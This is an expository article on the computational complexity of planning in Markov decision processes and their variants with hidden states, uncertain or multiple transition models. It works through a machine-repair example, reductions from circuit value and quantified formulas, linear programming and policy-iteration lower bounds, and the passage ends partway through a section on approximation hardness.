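# The computational complexity of planning when the state or the transition model is unknown

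## What are the planning problems, and what does it mean for one to be harder than another?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker who takes a series of actions with partly random effects. At each step the decision-maker sees the state of the world, picks an action and collects a reward. The state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. Planning means taking a full description of the model and computing a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible. MDPs are used in operations research, control theory, economics and artificial intelligence.

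Small changes to a planning problem can make it much harder to solve. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that a computer can solve an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) in polynomial time, but that the version with a partly hidden state is PSPACE-complete. This means the second problem almost certainly has no efficient algorithm. Understanding such results requires knowing the models, some vocabulary from complexity theory, and a few conventions for writing down a planning problem.

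### The Markov decision process

Suppose a workshop owns one machine, which is sound, worn or broken. Each day the owner either runs it or repairs it.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | run | 1 | sound 1/2, worn 1/2 |
| sound | repair | 0 | sound |
| worn | run | 1 | worn 1/2, broken 1/2 |
| worn | repair | 0 | sound |
| broken | either | 0 | broken |

This is a complete MDP with three states and two actions. The last column is the transition model. It rests on what Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, call the Markov assumption, which is that once the present state is known, knowing the past does not help predict the future. They point out that this is a property of the model, not of the world. If the machine's wear depended on the last two days of use, including both days in the state would give a larger model that satisfies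 the assumption.

The horizon is the number of steps over which rewards count, and it can change which action is best. With three days left and a worn machine, running it every day earns 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1.75 on average, while repairing it and then running it twice earns 2 for certain. With two days left, running it both days is better, earning 1.5 on average compared with 1 for repairing it first.

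If a problem has no last day, the total reward can be infinite. To keep it finite, researchers usually multiply a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and a machine that starts sound, running it every day is worth about 3.3, while running it when sound and repairing it when worn is worth about 6.9. Some researchers maximise the average reward per step instead.

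A policy is the rule the planner uses to choose actions. The most general kind, a history-dependent policy, assigns a probability to each action based on everything the planner has observed and done so far. A Markov policy uses only the current state and perhaps the time, while a memoryless policy uses only the current state. For example, a policy that repairs a worn machine with three days left but runs it with two days left is Markov but not memoryless. Any of these policies may be deterministic, with one action for each situation, or randomised. The planner can also randomise just once, by drawing a complete deterministic policy at the start and following it to the end. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* that, over a finite horizon, every such mixture has an equivalent policy that randomises step by step.

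### Hiding the state

If the machine is inside a locked housing, its owner can hear whether it is turning but cannot tell whether it is sound or worn. The problem is then a partially observable MDP (POMDP), which adds to the MDP a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which each state produces its own unique observation. The blind MDP is the opposite extreme, in which all states produce the same observation and the planner learns nothing from its observations.

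The owner can track a belief in place of the state. A belief is the probability distribution over the states given the history. If the machine starts sound and runs for two days, it is then sound with probability 1/4, worn with probability 1/2 and broken with probability 1/4. If it is still turning on the third morning, the owner can rule out the broken state, and the belief becomes 1/3 sound and 2/3 worn. If the owner had repaired it the day before, the belief would instead assign probability 1 to the sound state. The noise from the housing is the same in both cases, so a policy that uses only the current observation must treat them alike.

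### Leaving the probabilities open

Now suppose the housing is open again, but the owner knows only that running a worn machine breaks it with a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. This is a robust MDP, which replaces the single transition model with a set of possible models, called the uncertainty set, and judges a policy by its worst case over that set. Researchers often imagine an adversary, "nature", who picks the model from the set. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces the idea back to interval Markov chains in formal verification and to bounded-parameter MDPs in AI.

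With three days left, running a worn machine throughout is worth 2.31 if the breakdown probability is 1/4 and 1.31 if it is 3/4. Repairing it first is worth 2 in either case, so repairing is the robust choice, even though an owner who knew the probability was 1/4 would do better by running the machine.

### A short list of candidate models

In the last variant, the owner can see the machine's state and knows exactly how each of two makes behaves, but not which make this machine is. Running a worn machine of make A always breaks it, and repairing it works. Running a worn machine of make B does no harm, but trying to repair it destroys it. Otherwise both makes follow the table above. This is a multi-environment MDP, a finite list of MDPs over the same states and actions, one of which is the true one throughout. Each MDP in the list is called an environment. Other names for the model are multi-model,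 hidden-model, latent and concurrent MDP. If the state is also hidden, the model is a multi-environment POMDP.

With a worn machine and three days left, the values are as follows.

| First action | Make A | Make B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| repair | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| toss a coin | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The day's outcome reveals the make, but only after the owner has made the choice that mattered. The table also shows two ways of scoring a policy. An owner who thinks both makes are equally likely will look at the average, or prior-weighted value, and run the machine. An owner with no basis for such weights will look at the worst-case value and should toss the coin. Randomising never raises the best attainable value in an MDP or a POMDP, but it does raise the best worst-case value here. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*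 (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-step example in which a coin toss between two actions guarantees 0.75, although neither action is the best in either environment.

If the planner has prior weights, a multi-environment MDP is a POMDP whose hidden part, the name of the environment, never changes. Without weights it is not a POMDP, as Bovy and colleagues stress. It is closer to a robust MDP with a finite uncertainty set. This set differs from those that most robust-MDP algorithms handle, which are rectangular, meaning that the probabilities for each state, or each state and action, can be chosen independently of the others. In the example of the two makes, a rectangular set would include a model that combines make A's response to running with make B's response to repair, and the owner could then guarantee only 1 instead of 1.5. Brice and colleagues observe that allowing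 the model to change from step to step can be needlessly conservative when the environment is fixed but unknown.

### From the best policy to a yes/no question

Complexity theory mostly classifies questions with a yes or no answer. So instead of asking for the best policy, researchers ask whether a given model has a policy worth at least some number c. For the original machine, worn and with three days left, the answer is yes for c = 2 and no for c = 2.1. This change loses little, because each answer can halve the range in which the optimal value lies, and twenty answers can narrow it to about a millionth of its original width.

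Answering the question does not require producing the policy, which may be too large to write down. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for every history, and with two actions and two observations the number of histories quadruples at each step. In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk see little use in knowing that a plan exists if writing it down would take exponential space, and they restrict their questions to plans of bounded size. Size also matters in theory, because the definition of the class NP requires solutions to be short.

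### Classes and reductions

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is bounded by some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Lance Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. It is easy to check a proposed group, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group.

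To compare two problems one uses a reduction, an efficient translation of every instance of one problem into an instance of the other with the same answer. Miltzow (2026), in *Beyond Bits*, has a short one. It starts from 3-colouring, which asks whether one can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Take a real unknown x_v for each point v and demand that

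x_v(x_v − 1)(x_v − 2) = 0,

which forces x_v to be 0, 1 or 2. For every link between points u and v, demand also that x_u ≠ x_v. These constraints have a solution exactly when the colouring exists, and writing them down takes polynomial time. Anyone with a fast method for systems of polynomial constraints would therefore have a fast method for colouring. The inference does not run backwards. The translation shows that polynomial systems are at least as hard as colouring, and leaves open whether they are harder.

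A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it is also in the class. Reductions can be chained, so a problem can be proved hard by reducing one known hard problem to it. For NP the usual choice is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a logical formula built from clauses of three literals. A literal is a variable or its negation. A typical proof that a planning problem is NP-hard shows how to turn such a formula into an instance of the planning problem in which some policy is worth at least c exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

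Above NP lies PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. It contains NP because a program can try all witnesses one after another and reuse the same memory. EXPTIME, the problems solvable in exponential time, contains PSPACE in turn: a program with m bits of memory has only about 2^m different configurations, and if it ever repeats one it loops for ever. Hence

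P ⊆ NP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXPTIME.

Three further labels come up in planning:

- NP ∩ coNP holds the problems in which "no" answers have short witnesses as well as "yes" answers. Such a problem cannot be NP-complete unless NP = coNP, which few researchers expect.
- ∃ℝ holds the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE, because a solution may consist of irrational numbers with no short description. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, lowered the upper bound from PSPACE to the counting hierarchy, a family of classes inside PSPACE based on counting witnesses.
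- An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm answers correctly on every input, however long it runs.

A classical theorem separates P from EXPTIME, so at least one of the three inclusions in the chain is strict, but nobody has proved which. Most theorists believe that all three are. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT needs exponential time, and raised it a point after an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP was proved in November 2026. Fortnow, in the Computational Complexity post of 3 December, believes that P ≠ NP but doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime.

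An NP-hard planning problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P equals NP, and a PSPACE-hard one has none unless P equals PSPACE. Without any such condition, an EXPTIME-hard problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, and an undecidable problem has no algorithm that solves every instance.

### How to write the problem down

These classes measure time and memory against the length of the input, so the same planning problem can change class when someone writes it differently.

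The way the model is described has the largest effect on how hard planning is. One can list every state and give the transition probabilities as tables, or describe states by their features and say how each action changes each feature. Boutilier and colleagues use an office robot with five possible locations, five degrees of tidiness and four yes/no features, which makes 400 states. Twenty more yes/no features would bring the number above 400 million while adding perhaps a page to the description. Littman and colleagues report that for such compact descriptions, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, even when the planner can always see the state. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tables can still take exponential time in the length of a compact description, because the tables can be exponentially longer. Hardness results for tables also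 apply to compact descriptions, because a compact description can express a small table.

The encoding of the horizon raises a similar issue. A horizon of 1,000 takes ten digits in binary but a thousand strokes in unary, which uses one stroke per step. A method that works through the steps one by one is therefore polynomial in the unary length but exponential in the binary length. Bovy and colleagues follow the usual convention of writing the horizon in unary and the tables as fractions with binary numerators and denominators. Brice and colleagues do the same because the 1987 paper did, and they know of no result that settles the complexity of finite-horizon POMDPs with a binary horizon.

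In discounted problems, the discount factor γ serves as the horizon. If γ is fixed at 0.9 and no reward exceeds 1, everything after the hundredth step is worth less than 0.0003 in total, so a planner can ignore it with little loss. But if γ is part of the input, writing γ = 1 − 2^(−b) takes only about b bits, and rewards then matter for roughly 2^b steps. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) is therefore polynomial for any fixed γ but exponential when γ can vary with the input.

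Finally, one can ask for the value exactly or only approximately. In the approximate version of the yes/no question, either answer is acceptable when c is within a tolerance ε of the true value. For the owner who tosses a coin over the two makes, with ε = 0.1, either answer is acceptable for any c between 1.4 and 1.6. Proving that the approximate question is hard is the stronger result, since any method that answers the exact question also answers the approximate one. If only the exact question is hard, a policy within ε of the best may still be easy to find.

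## Why is planning easy when the state is visible and the model is known?

A planner who sees the state and knows the model can work backwards from the last day. Let r(s, a) be the reward for action a in state s, let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that the next state is s′, and let v_t(s) be the highest expected reward from state s with t steps left. Then v_0(s) = 0 for every state, and for t ≥ 1

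v_t(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v_{t−1}(s′) ].

This is the Bellman equation, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s. The bracket adds the immediate reward to the average of what the planner can still earn from the next state. Backward induction, or value iteration, computes v_1 from v_0, then v_2 from v_1, and so on up to the horizon, recording the best action for each state at each step. For the workshop's machine, it gives the following values.

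| Days left | Sound | Worn | Broken | Best action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | run |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | run |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2 | 0 | repair |
| 4 | 3.375 | 2.75 | 0 | repair |

The earlier figures for a worn machine with three days left can now be computed from the row above alone. Running is worth 1 + 1/2 · 1.5 + 1/2 · 0 = 1.75, and repairing is worth 0 + 2 = 2.

With n states, k actions and a horizon of H steps, the method computes nk values per step, one for each state-action pair. Each value takes n multiplications, so the total is Hkn² multiplications and about as many additions. For 50 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, that is 100,000 multiplications, even though there are 2^1000 deterministic Markov policies.

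### Two properties that make it work

The first property is the Markov assumption that the past affects the future only through the current state. The planner therefore needs one number for each state and step instead of one for each history. In the example with 50 states, that is 1,000 numbers.

The second is that the best choice at one state never conflicts with the best choice at another. The Bellman equation takes a separate maximum at each state, and because probabilities are never negative, raising the value of one state never lowers the value of another. So a single policy is optimal from every starting state. A small change to the rules can remove this property. For example, if the owner of a larger plant could use an expensive action in only one of two states, the better state for it might depend on where the plant started, and the planner would have to weigh one start against the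 other.

The variants in later sections each lose at least one of these properties.

### Discounted problems and linear programming

A discounted problem without a last day has no final row from which to work backwards. But the time left is now always the same, so the values no longer depend on t, and the optimal values v* satisfy

v*(s) = max_a [ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v*(s′) ].

An action that attains the maximum at s is optimal on every visit to s, so some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. Repeated finite-horizon updates converge to v*. The error shrinks by a factor of γ with each update, so convergence is slow when γ is close to 1.

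Linear programming finds v* directly. A linear program asks for the numbers that minimise a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities. Here the unknowns are the values v(s), and the program is to

minimise Σ_s v(s), subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′) for every state s and action a.

Replacing the maximum with one inequality per action makes the problem linear. If numbers v satisfy all the inequalities, then whatever the planner does at s, the first reward plus the discounted average of v at the next state is at most v(s). Applying the same bound at each later state shows that no policy earns more than v(s) from s, because what remains after t steps shrinks in proportion to γ^t. The optimal values v* also satisfy the inequalities, so they are the smallest solution at every state simultaneously, and minimising the sum gives v*. Because of the second property, this minimisation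 involves no trade-off between states, and any other positive weights would give the same answer.

For the machine with γ = 0.9, the inequalities that matter are

- v(sound) ≥ 1 + 0.45 v(sound) + 0.45 v(worn), for running a sound machine;
- v(worn) ≥ 0.9 v(sound), for repairing a worn one.

Both inequalities hold with equality at the optimum, which gives v(sound) ≈ 6.90 and v(worn) ≈ 6.21. Running a worn machine is worth only 1 + 0.45 · 6.21 ≈ 3.79, so that inequality has slack. The planner's policy is to pick, in each state, an action whose inequality is tight.

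### The hardest problems in P

These results place planning in P, but they leave open whether using many processors could make it much faster. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the finite-horizon, discounted and average-reward problems are all P-complete. If any of them could be solved in time polynomial in the logarithm of the input length on polynomially many processors, then so could every problem in P, which few researchers expect. The reductions used to prove P-completeness must be very simple, for instance using only logarithmic memory, because a polynomial-time reduction could just solve the original problem.

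The reduction starts from the circuit value problem, which asks whether the output of a Boolean circuit is true when all the inputs are given. Circuits of AND and OR gates are enough, because one can push every negation down to the inputs. Each gate becomes a state:

- At an OR gate the planner has two actions, each leading to one of the two gates or inputs that feed it.
- At an AND gate the planner has no choice, and chance picks one of the two feeding gates or inputs with probability 1/2 each.
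- A true input pays 1 and a false input pays 0, after which nothing more happens.

The process starts at the output gate. An OR state has the larger of its two successors' values, which is 1 exactly when at least one of them is 1. An AND state has their average, which is 1 exactly when both are 1. By induction from the inputs, every true gate has value 1 and every false gate has a value below 1. A policy worth at least 1 therefore exists exactly when the circuit's output is true. For example, if x is true and y and z are false in (x OR y) AND z, the planner picks x at the OR gate, but chance leads to z half the time, so the output has value 1/2.

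This version has a finite horizon of at most the circuit's depth plus one step. The average-reward version gives a reward of 1 at every step once a true input is reached. The discounted version adds dummy states so that every path from the output to an input takes the same number of steps d, and sets the target value to γ^d.

The reduction uses chance to build its AND gates, so it fails for deterministic problems. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that the deterministic versions of all three problems have very fast parallel algorithms. For a finite horizon, this is possible because a deterministic plan is a walk through a graph. The best walk of 2t steps from s to s′ consists of a best walk of t steps to some midpoint and a best walk of t steps from there to s′. Each round of work handles all pairs of states in parallel and doubles the length of the walks, so ten rounds cover a horizon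 of 1,000. In a random process, the planner cannot choose the midpoint and must have a plan for each state that might occur.

### Long horizons written in binary

Backward induction takes one round per step, which is exponentially many when the horizon is written in binary. The 1987 paper left open whether a faster algorithm exists. Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues (2018) proved in *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

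A planner that keeps only the latest row of values can still need about H binary digits to store a single value after H steps, because the value can halve at every step. Balaji and colleagues prove hardness by a chain of reductions that begins with an arbitrary exponential-time computation. They encode the contents of the computer's memory as large integers in a simple program, whose steps update the integers by linear formulas. They then express the program as a small function, built from maximum and addition, that is applied to its own output exponentially many times. The Bellman update is also a small function built from maxima and weighted sums, and the last reductions turn the iteration into an MDP.

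Deterministic problems remain easy even when the horizon is exponentially long, because doubling needs only about 60 rounds for a horizon of 2^60. Discounted problems also remain easy, which is more surprising, because rewards matter for exponentially many steps when γ is very close to 1. The linear program still has the same size as before. It doesn't have to represent each step separately, because the optimal action at each state does not depend on the time. With a finite horizon, the best action may keep changing as the deadline approaches. Balaji and colleagues' result implies that, unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, these changes do not always follow a pattern simple enough to find and check in polynomial memory.

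### Strongly polynomial linear programming

The ellipsoid method, which Leonid Khachiyan published in 1979, solves linear programs in polynomial time, but its bound is only weakly polynomial. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that longer numbers in the input make each arithmetic operation slower and also increase the number of operations. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids the second effect because its number of operations depends only on how many numbers the input contains. Its intermediate results also stay polynomial in length.

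The ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of open problems for the 21st century was whether linear programming has such an algorithm. It was still open in February 2026, when *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial* (Natura, 2026) described one possible route to a solution. On 24 November OpenAI published *Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming*, which gives an algorithm. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) discusses it alongside other results on linear programming from the same release.

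For a discounted MDP with n states and m state–action pairs, the program above has n unknowns and m inequalities, so its coefficients, right-hand sides and weights total mn + m + n numbers. The discount factor γ appears only in the coefficients, each of which takes at most one multiplication and one subtraction to compute. OpenAI's algorithm therefore finds v* in a number of operations polynomial in n and m, and checking which inequalities are tight then yields an optimal policy. Moving γ from 0.9 to 1 − 2^(−1000) makes the arithmetic more laborious, but the bound on the number of operations does not depend on γ.

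Before this, researchers had strongly polynomial bounds for general MDPs only when γ was fixed, because the bounds grew with 1/(1 − γ). Ian Post and Yinyu Ye had removed this dependence in 2015, but only for deterministic transitions. The average-reward problem also has a linear program, with two unknowns per state, so a strongly polynomial algorithm can now compute the optimal average reward too. These results don't change the complexity class, since discounted planning was already in P.

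### How policy iteration can be slow on an easy problem

Planners often use policy iteration, which Ronald Howard proposed in 1960, instead of the methods above. It starts from any memoryless policy and finds its value at every state by solving n linear equations. It then switches every state to the action that looks best given those values, and repeats until no switch helps. Each round gives a better policy, so the procedure must end, and it ends at an optimal policy. Another version, Dantzig's rule, comes from the simplex method for linear programming and makes only the switch with the largest immediate gain before evaluating the policy again.

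Ye proved in 2011 that both versions are strongly polynomial when γ is fixed. Without a fixed γ, Howard's version can take exponentially many rounds. John Fearnley constructed average-reward examples in 2010, and Romain Hollanders and colleagues constructed discounted ones in 2012. Both constructions rely on random transitions. For deterministic MDPs, the known lower bounds were only quadratic, and one conjecture was that the number of rounds never exceeds the number of state–action pairs in the average-reward case.

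Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, refuted that conjecture and proved exponential lower bounds for policy iteration on both the discounted and the average-reward problem. Their discounted MDP acts as a binary counter. Each group of states represents one bit, and the action at the group's first state gives the bit's value. Extra states detect whether all the lower bits are 1. When they are, the next bit switches to 1 and the lower bits reset to 0. The reward gained from the new 1 is larger than the loss from the resets, so each count is a better policy than the one before. A counter with d bits takes 118d + 9 states in the main construction. A 100-bit counter therefore has 11,809 states, and policy iteration goes through about 10^30 bit settings in counting order before it stops.

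This does not contradict Ye's result for fixed γ. The construction sets 1 − γ below 4^(−N), where N is the number of states, so a bound that grows with 1/(1 − γ) is also exponential. Huge rewards are not essential, since the number of rounds still grows faster than any polynomial in another version where every reward is a whole number from 0 to 88.

The lower bound applies to the number of steps one procedure takes, but much shorter sequences of improving switches exist for the same MDPs. If the current policy is not optimal, then in at least one state where it differs from an optimal policy, switching to the optimal policy's action must be an improvement. Otherwise, following the optimal policy's actions throughout could not earn more. Each such switch removes one difference, so at most n improving switches lead to the optimum. The difficulty is knowing which improving switches to make.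 Howard's version selects the action in each state using the current values, which are out of date as soon as the other states' actions switch too. Dantzig's rule re-evaluates the policy after every switch, and for deterministic MDPs it is strongly polynomial with any discount factor. Zhong and Ye prove a matching result for average rewards, with at most a constant times N³M² log²(2N) switches for N states and M state–action pairs.

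One can also solve a deterministic discounted MDP without improving policies at all. Under a memoryless policy, the process follows some path and then goes round a cycle for ever. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games with a Fixed Number*, compute the best discounted reward D_a(s, u) over all walks of exactly a steps from s to u, and then maximise

D_a(s, u) + γ^a · D_b(u, u) / (1 − γ^b)

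over the meeting point u, the path length a and the cycle length b. For each start there are at most n³ combinations, which for the 100-bit counter is under two trillion.

Finding an optimal policy can be far easier than predicting the steps policy iteration will take to reach one. According to Balaji and colleagues, John Fearnley and Rahul Savani proved that determining the outcome of a run of policy iteration is PSPACE-complete.

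Policy iteration is fast in practice, and for deterministic problems this now has a partial explanation. In *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) add a little random noise to the rewards of a worst-case instance and run a variant that restarts with discount factors ever closer to 1. The expected number of rounds is then polynomial in the size of the instance and the noise parameters. Their result is for two-player games, which include deterministic MDPs as the case where the opponent controls no states. For general MDPs, where transitions can be random, however, Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 2023 that policy iteration can need more than polynomial time even after such noise is added.

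## Why does hiding the state make planning PSPACE-complete, and undecidable over an infinite horizon?

In an ordinary MDP, the planner looks up the current state in a table of values. A planner who cannot see the state can look up a belief instead. Suppose the belief is b, the planner takes action a and then observes o. Let O(o | s′, a) be the probability of that observation when action a has led to state s′. By Bayes' rule the new belief is

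b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σ_s P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / Pr(o | b, a),

where Pr(o | b, a) is the overall probability of the observation. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The planner always knows its own belief. Barry, Barry and Aaronson (2014), in *Quantum POMDPs*, explain that one can therefore treat the beliefs as the states of a new, fully visible problem, the belief MDP, whose optimal policy is also optimal for the POMDP. If b^{a,o} stands for the updated belief, the Bellman equation becomes

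v_t(b) = max_a [ Σ_s b(s) · r(s, a) + Σ_o Pr(o | b, a) · v_{t−1}(b^{a,o}) ].

Here the planner knows the reward function but does not observe the rewards it earns, because they could reveal the state.

For the machine in the locked housing, let p be the probability that a machine which is still turning is worn. Repairing it sets p to 0. If the owner runs it, it is still turning the next morning with probability 1 − p/2, and p then becomes 1/(2 − p). The values for one, two and three days left are

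v_1(p) = 1, v_2(p) = 2 − p/2, v_3(p) = max(2.75 − p, 2).

With three days left, the owner should run the machine if p is below 3/4 and repair it if p is above. After two days of running, p is 2/3 and running is worth about 2.08. If the housing weren't locked, the owner could look inside and would earn 2.25 on average, about 0.17 more.

The belief MDP has both properties that make ordinary planning easy, but it has far too many states. The machine has only three states, yet running it day after day takes p through 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on without end. In general, with k actions and q observations, there can be up to (kq)^t different beliefs after t steps.

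Exact algorithms avoid listing beliefs by storing v_t as the maximum of finitely many linear functions, as in v_3 above. Each linear function gives the value of one plan for the remaining days. The number of plans also grows rapidly. With two actions and two observations, there are 128 plans for three days and 2^1023 for ten. An algorithm can discard the many plans that are never the best, but Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) report in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* that the exact algorithms of the time still needed exponential time in the worst case.

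None of this proves that planning is hard. In the workshop, p can take only t + 1 values after t days, so backward induction on the belief MDP is fast. A hardness proof needs a family of POMDPs that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve unless P equals PSPACE.

### The reduction from quantified formulas

The standard PSPACE-complete problem is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. Such a formula has the form ∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … φ, where φ is a list of clauses that must all hold. One can read it as a game between two players who set the variables in order. One player sets the variables marked ∃ ("there exists") and tries to make φ true, while the opponent sets those marked ∀ ("for all") and tries to make it false. The formula is true if the ∃ player has a strategy that beats every choice the opponent makes.

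The reduction in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* turns this game into a POMDP:

1. Chance draws one of the m clauses, all equally likely. The planner never learns which.
2. The variables come up in order. The planner sets each existential variable by its choice of action. Chance sets each universal variable by tossing a fair coin, and the planner sees the result.
3. After the last variable, the process pays 1 if the hidden clause is true and 0 if it is false.

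The state records the hidden clause, the next variable, whether the clause is already true and the latest coin toss. With m clauses and n variables, that makes about 4mn states. The final reward depends only on the hidden clause, so the state doesn't need to record the whole assignment, which would take exponentially many states. But the planner may need to remember every earlier coin toss to choose the next value well.

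If the formula is true, the planner can follow the winning strategy, which makes every clause true whatever the coins show, so the value is 1. If the formula is false, then under any policy at least one sequence of coin tosses leaves a clause false. With r universal variables and m clauses, that sequence has probability 1/2^r, and the hidden clause is a false one with probability at least 1/m. The value is therefore at most 1 − 1/(m·2^r), so the formula is true exactly when some policy has value at least 1.

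In the original version, a false clause incurs a penalty, and the equivalent question is whether the planner can achieve an expected cost of zero. *Erratum*, by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, corrects the horizon to 2n + 2 steps, which is short enough that the construction stays polynomial even with the horizon written in unary.

The clauses (z ∨ y) and (¬z ∨ ¬y) together require z and y to differ. The planner sets z and chance sets y. If y comes first, the formula is ∀y ∃z, and the planner can see y before giving z the opposite value. This makes both clauses true, so the value is 1. If z comes first, the formula is ∃z ∀y, which is false. If the planner then sets z to true, the rewards are as follows.

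| Hidden clause | y true | y false |
|---|---|---|
| z ∨ y | 1 | 1 |
| ¬z ∨ ¬y | 0 | 1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the value is 0.75, which equals 1 − 1/(2·2). Setting z to false gives the same result.

The construction works only if the clause is hidden. If the planner could see the clause, it would set z to true for (z ∨ y) and to false for (¬z ∨ ¬y), and earn 1 even with z first. It could solve each clause separately, just as it can choose a separate action for each state in an ordinary MDP. When the clause is hidden, the planner must use the same value of z for both clauses. Its belief then amounts to a list of the clauses that are already true, and different assignments can produce exponentially many such lists. Since the clause never changes, the construction is also a multi-environment MDP with one environment per clause.

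### Why polynomial memory is enough

A program can compute the value of any POMDP by exploring its histories depth first. At each history, it tries the actions in turn. For each action, it recursively finds the value of the longer history that each possible observation produces, then adds up the results. It keeps only the best total so far and reuses the memory for the next action.

At any moment, the program stores a single history, the beliefs along it and some running totals. With 50 states, two actions, two observations and 20 steps, there are about 10^12 complete histories, but the beliefs along any one of them take only about 1,000 numbers. The numbers also stay short if the program skips the division in the belief update and uses the joint probabilities of states and observations. Each step then adds only about as many digits to each number as the model's own probabilities have.

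Finite-horizon planning is therefore in PSPACE, and the reduction shows that it is PSPACE-complete. The argument uses few properties of the belief, so it also works for quantum systems. Barry and colleagues replace the belief with a quantum state and show that planning over a polynomial horizon is still in PSPACE.

The 1987 paper also argues that even unlimited time to prepare in advance would most likely not let a planner act optimally in polynomial time and with polynomial memory. In the formula game, a small, fast program for playing optimally would be a short witness that the formula is true. One could guess the program and then ask whether it wins for every sequence of coin tosses. That question has only two layers of quantifiers, "there is a program" and "for all tosses", whereas a quantified formula can alternate between ∃ and ∀ as often as it has variables. Few complexity theorists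 believe that all these alternations can be reduced to two.

### Planning without observations

A planner that receives no observations can earn no more reward than one that does, but its problem is easier to classify. In a blind MDP, the history contains only the planner's own actions, so a deterministic policy is a list of H actions. We can check a list by updating the state probabilities H times and adding up the expected rewards. Good policies therefore have short witnesses, which puts the problem in NP.

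It is also NP-hard, by the same reduction without the coin tosses. The process picks one clause at random from a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses and hides the choice from the planner, which then sets all the variables in a fixed order. If some assignment makes every clause true, the value is 1, and otherwise it is at most 1 − 1/m. Lusena and colleagues' version has nm + n + 3 states, or 40,103 for 100 variables and 400 clauses.

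Planning is in P when the planner sees the full state, PSPACE-complete when it gets partial observations, and NP-complete when it gets none, so the complexity does not rise steadily as the planner sees less. Partial observations are harder to handle than none because a good policy has to respond to them, and the number of observation sequences it must cover grows exponentially with the horizon.

These results assume that the input lists the states in tables. For compact descriptions, even checking a blind plan is hard. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether a given list of actions reaches a goal with high enough probability is complete for PP, the class of problems that can be solved by deciding whether more than half of a program's random runs succeed. Finding such a list is complete for NP^PP, where a program can guess a candidate and then check it by solving a PP problem.

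### Approximately optimal plans

In the reduction from quantified formulas, a false formula can have a value as close to 1 as 1 − 1/(m·2^r), so an algorithm with a modest error could not tell it from a true one. The reduction therefore does not settle whether good approximations are easy to find, but Lusena and colleagues showed that they are not.

For blind planning, they put m² copies of the clause game in a row and pay 1 only if the planner gets through all of them. If the formula is satisfiable, the value is still 1. If it isn't, each copy stops the planner with probability at least 1/m, so the value is at most

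(1 − 1/m)^(m²) ≤ e^(−m).

With ten clauses, that is below 0.00005. A polynomial-time algorithm that always found a plan worth at least 1% of the best would therefore prove P = NP.

For quantified formulas, repetition alone would take exponentially many copies to widen a gap of 1/(m·2^r), so Lusena and colleagues start instead from Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem that IP = PSPACE. Its proof translates any problem in PSPACE into a game against coin tosses. For any chosen constant c, the planner's best chance of winning is above 1 − 2^(−c) if the answer is yes and below 2^(−c) if it is no.

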